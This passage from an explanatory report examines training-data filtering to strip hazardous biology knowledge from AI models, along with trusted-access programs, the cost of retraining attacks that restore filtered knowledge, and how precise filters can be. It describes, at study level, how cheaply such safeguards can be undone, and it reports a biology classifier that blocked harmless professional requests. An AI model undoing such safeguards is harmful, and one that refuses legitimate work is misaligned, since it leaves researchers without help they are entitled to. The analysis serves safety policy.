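The method also handled missing labels better than filtering did. When half of the training data had no labels, models with their modules deleted predicted the sensitive text as well as an ordinary model trained with 60 percent of the compute. Filtered models matched an ordinary model trained with 85 percent, so filtering removed much less. The team suspects that once a module specializes in a subject, it also stores much of what the model learns from similar unlabeled text.

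This is promising for a genre that a filter labels badly, but it doesn't test that case directly. The sensitive text was research literature and code, so the labeled and unlabeled examples were much alike. A virology module trained on papers might not capture what a model learns from an unlabeled catalog. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that the company has not used the method in any production model and may never do so.

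Companies already vet users, but mainly to decide which requests a model will answer. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires organizations to prove their identity, show that their research purpose fits their mission, have controls against misuse by insiders, and report suspected unauthorized access within 24 hours. The approved uses extend beyond laboratory science to regulatory, quality-assurance and compliance work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a verification program that lets life scientists apply for advanced capabilities.

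Such programs favor people with institutional backing. An inventor working alone or a safety officer at a small firm may have a good reason to ask about a patent but no way to meet the conditions. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which is open to select institutions, acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers.

### How cheaply someone can restore the knowledge

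Text from public catalogs and patents stays public after a filter removes it from the training data, so someone with an open-weight model can try to train the model on it. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) measured the cost of doing this in October 2026. The models in that study learned from biological sequences, not text, so the result doesn't carry over directly to catalogs or patents.

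The team trained models of up to 3 billion parameters with and without proteins from viruses. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and hardly affected their performance on other proteins. Further training on the removed sequences restored almost all of the lost performance and cost less than $80 in computing time, even for the largest model.

The price doesn't include finding and preparing the data, which the team considered reasonable because most of the relevant sequences are public. Preparing useful text from catalogs could take much more work. Restoring performance also cost more in larger models. However, the team estimates that running O'Brien and colleagues' retraining attack on their language models once would cost about $50 for someone who already had a suitable dataset.

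Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data. For published patents and catalogs, controlling access to the data would mean withdrawing documents, and RAND reviewed federal maps and found few worth restricting.

Training a model against the removed text, as Glarou and Jaggi did, makes the removed knowledge harder to restore. But a filter error can then have two effects. If the filter misses a catalog page, the model learns from it as it would from any other text, and the developer never uses that page to train against the knowledge. If the filter wrongly removes a safety manual, the model loses the manual and may also be trained against it.

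### What legitimate users would lose

Many people use patents, regulations and data sheets in their work. An inventor checks whether someone has already patented a hive vent, and an engineer checks whether a plastic will soften in the sun. A safety officer looks up how to store a cleaning fluid, and compliance staff look up which rules apply to a honey label. A model with web search can fetch some of these documents for them, but it can also fetch them for someone with bad intentions.

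The published tests barely measure these losses. Chen and colleagues found no significant harm to performance on general knowledge, mathematics, prose, code or natural science at their chosen threshold, but none of those tests involves comparing two patents or interpreting a regulation. A developer who plans to drop a genre should first write questions that do, and use them to test models trained with and without that genre.

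Recent experience with blocked requests suggests how broad restrictions can hinder legitimate work. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that sent almost all biology questions to an older, weaker model. Users complained that harmless requests triggered it, sometimes in the middle of a task. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier that enforces them, which reduced these diversions by about 85 percent. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the model still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

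Mistakes in a training-data filter are harder to correct than mistaken refusals. Users can see a refusal and complain about it, but they may not realize that a poor answer about a patent comes from missing training text. Even if the developer finds the mistake, it has to train the model further to restore the knowledge.

### How precise can filtering be?

Researchers disagree about how precisely a filter can separate hazardous knowledge from the science around it. Chen and colleagues concluded that they could separate the two effectively, and O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored near chance on the hardest version of WMDP without losing unrelated abilities. Rathi and Radford are also optimistic, but call filtering "a blunt instrument". They point out that a classifier removes text about a subject, but some of the text that builds a dangerous ability may look unrelated to that subject.

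Lee, Han and Yun are more skeptical. They argue that hazardous and harmless biology share words, concepts and causal explanations, so trying to remove one damages the other. They also found that models refused more selectively when they retained more of the hazardous knowledge. The correlation was moderate, at 0.54 across 24 training runs, and the models had already learned the subject, so the finding supports their method more than it counts against filtering from the start. Roland and colleagues take a middle position, warning that some abilities may be too entangled for any method to separate.

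The disagreement is partly about larger models. Filtering became more effective as models grew in Rathi and Radford's experiments, and it did so up to 5 billion parameters in Roland and colleagues' experiments. But Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous ability from the few examples the filter misses. If so, a small genre that the filter covers badly would matter more in the strongest models than these experiments suggest.

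Precision may also depend on the genre. The spacing between hive frames is a single figure, and a filter can remove it from a data sheet without affecting what a model knows about physics. A patent that explains why a vent keeps the hive dry uses the same physics as a textbook, so removing the explanation could affect that knowledge. Filters may therefore be more precise on data sheets than on patents, if they recognize the relevant figures at all, but nobody seems to have tested this.

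### Who could act

Developers have the most options and can treat each genre differently. For short product pages, retraining the filter and then setting a separate threshold seems a reasonable start. Passage removal suits long patents and catalogs better. Regulations are probably worth keeping whole unless an audit finds a specific problem, because compliance work depends on exact wording. In each case, the developer should measure recall again on a fresh sample and check the effect on legitimate work.

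Fixing a filter may benefit more than one model. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying it filtered the data for an open-weight model by reusing earlier work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards. If a company reuses a filter, any genre the filter handles badly is a problem in every model trained with it, so the filter is worth fixing.

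Maintainers of public datasets could label patents, tenders and regulatory filings as separate genres, which would let each developer choose how to filter them. Deleting documents from a shared dataset is riskier. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods can serve censorship, warns that changes to public data can shape other developers' models without those developers knowing. Maintainers who remove documents should therefore say how much they removed from each genre and why, but keep the list of hazardous documents confidential.

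Patent offices could publish cleaner text, with the description, claims and tables separated. This would help ordinary users and improve filtering, which scanning errors now make harder. Examiners know the technical fields and the genre, so some could label samples for a developer under a confidentiality agreement. The patents themselves would remain public.

Regulators could help in the same way with tenders and regulatory filings, since their staff know what the documents are for. They could also ask developers to report recall by genre, using a common definition and a stated margin of error, and to let independent experts check a sample in private. An agency that funds such checks could require a second measurement of how well the filtered model handles patents, safety sheets and regulations, so that a developer couldn't improve its recall just by discarding them.
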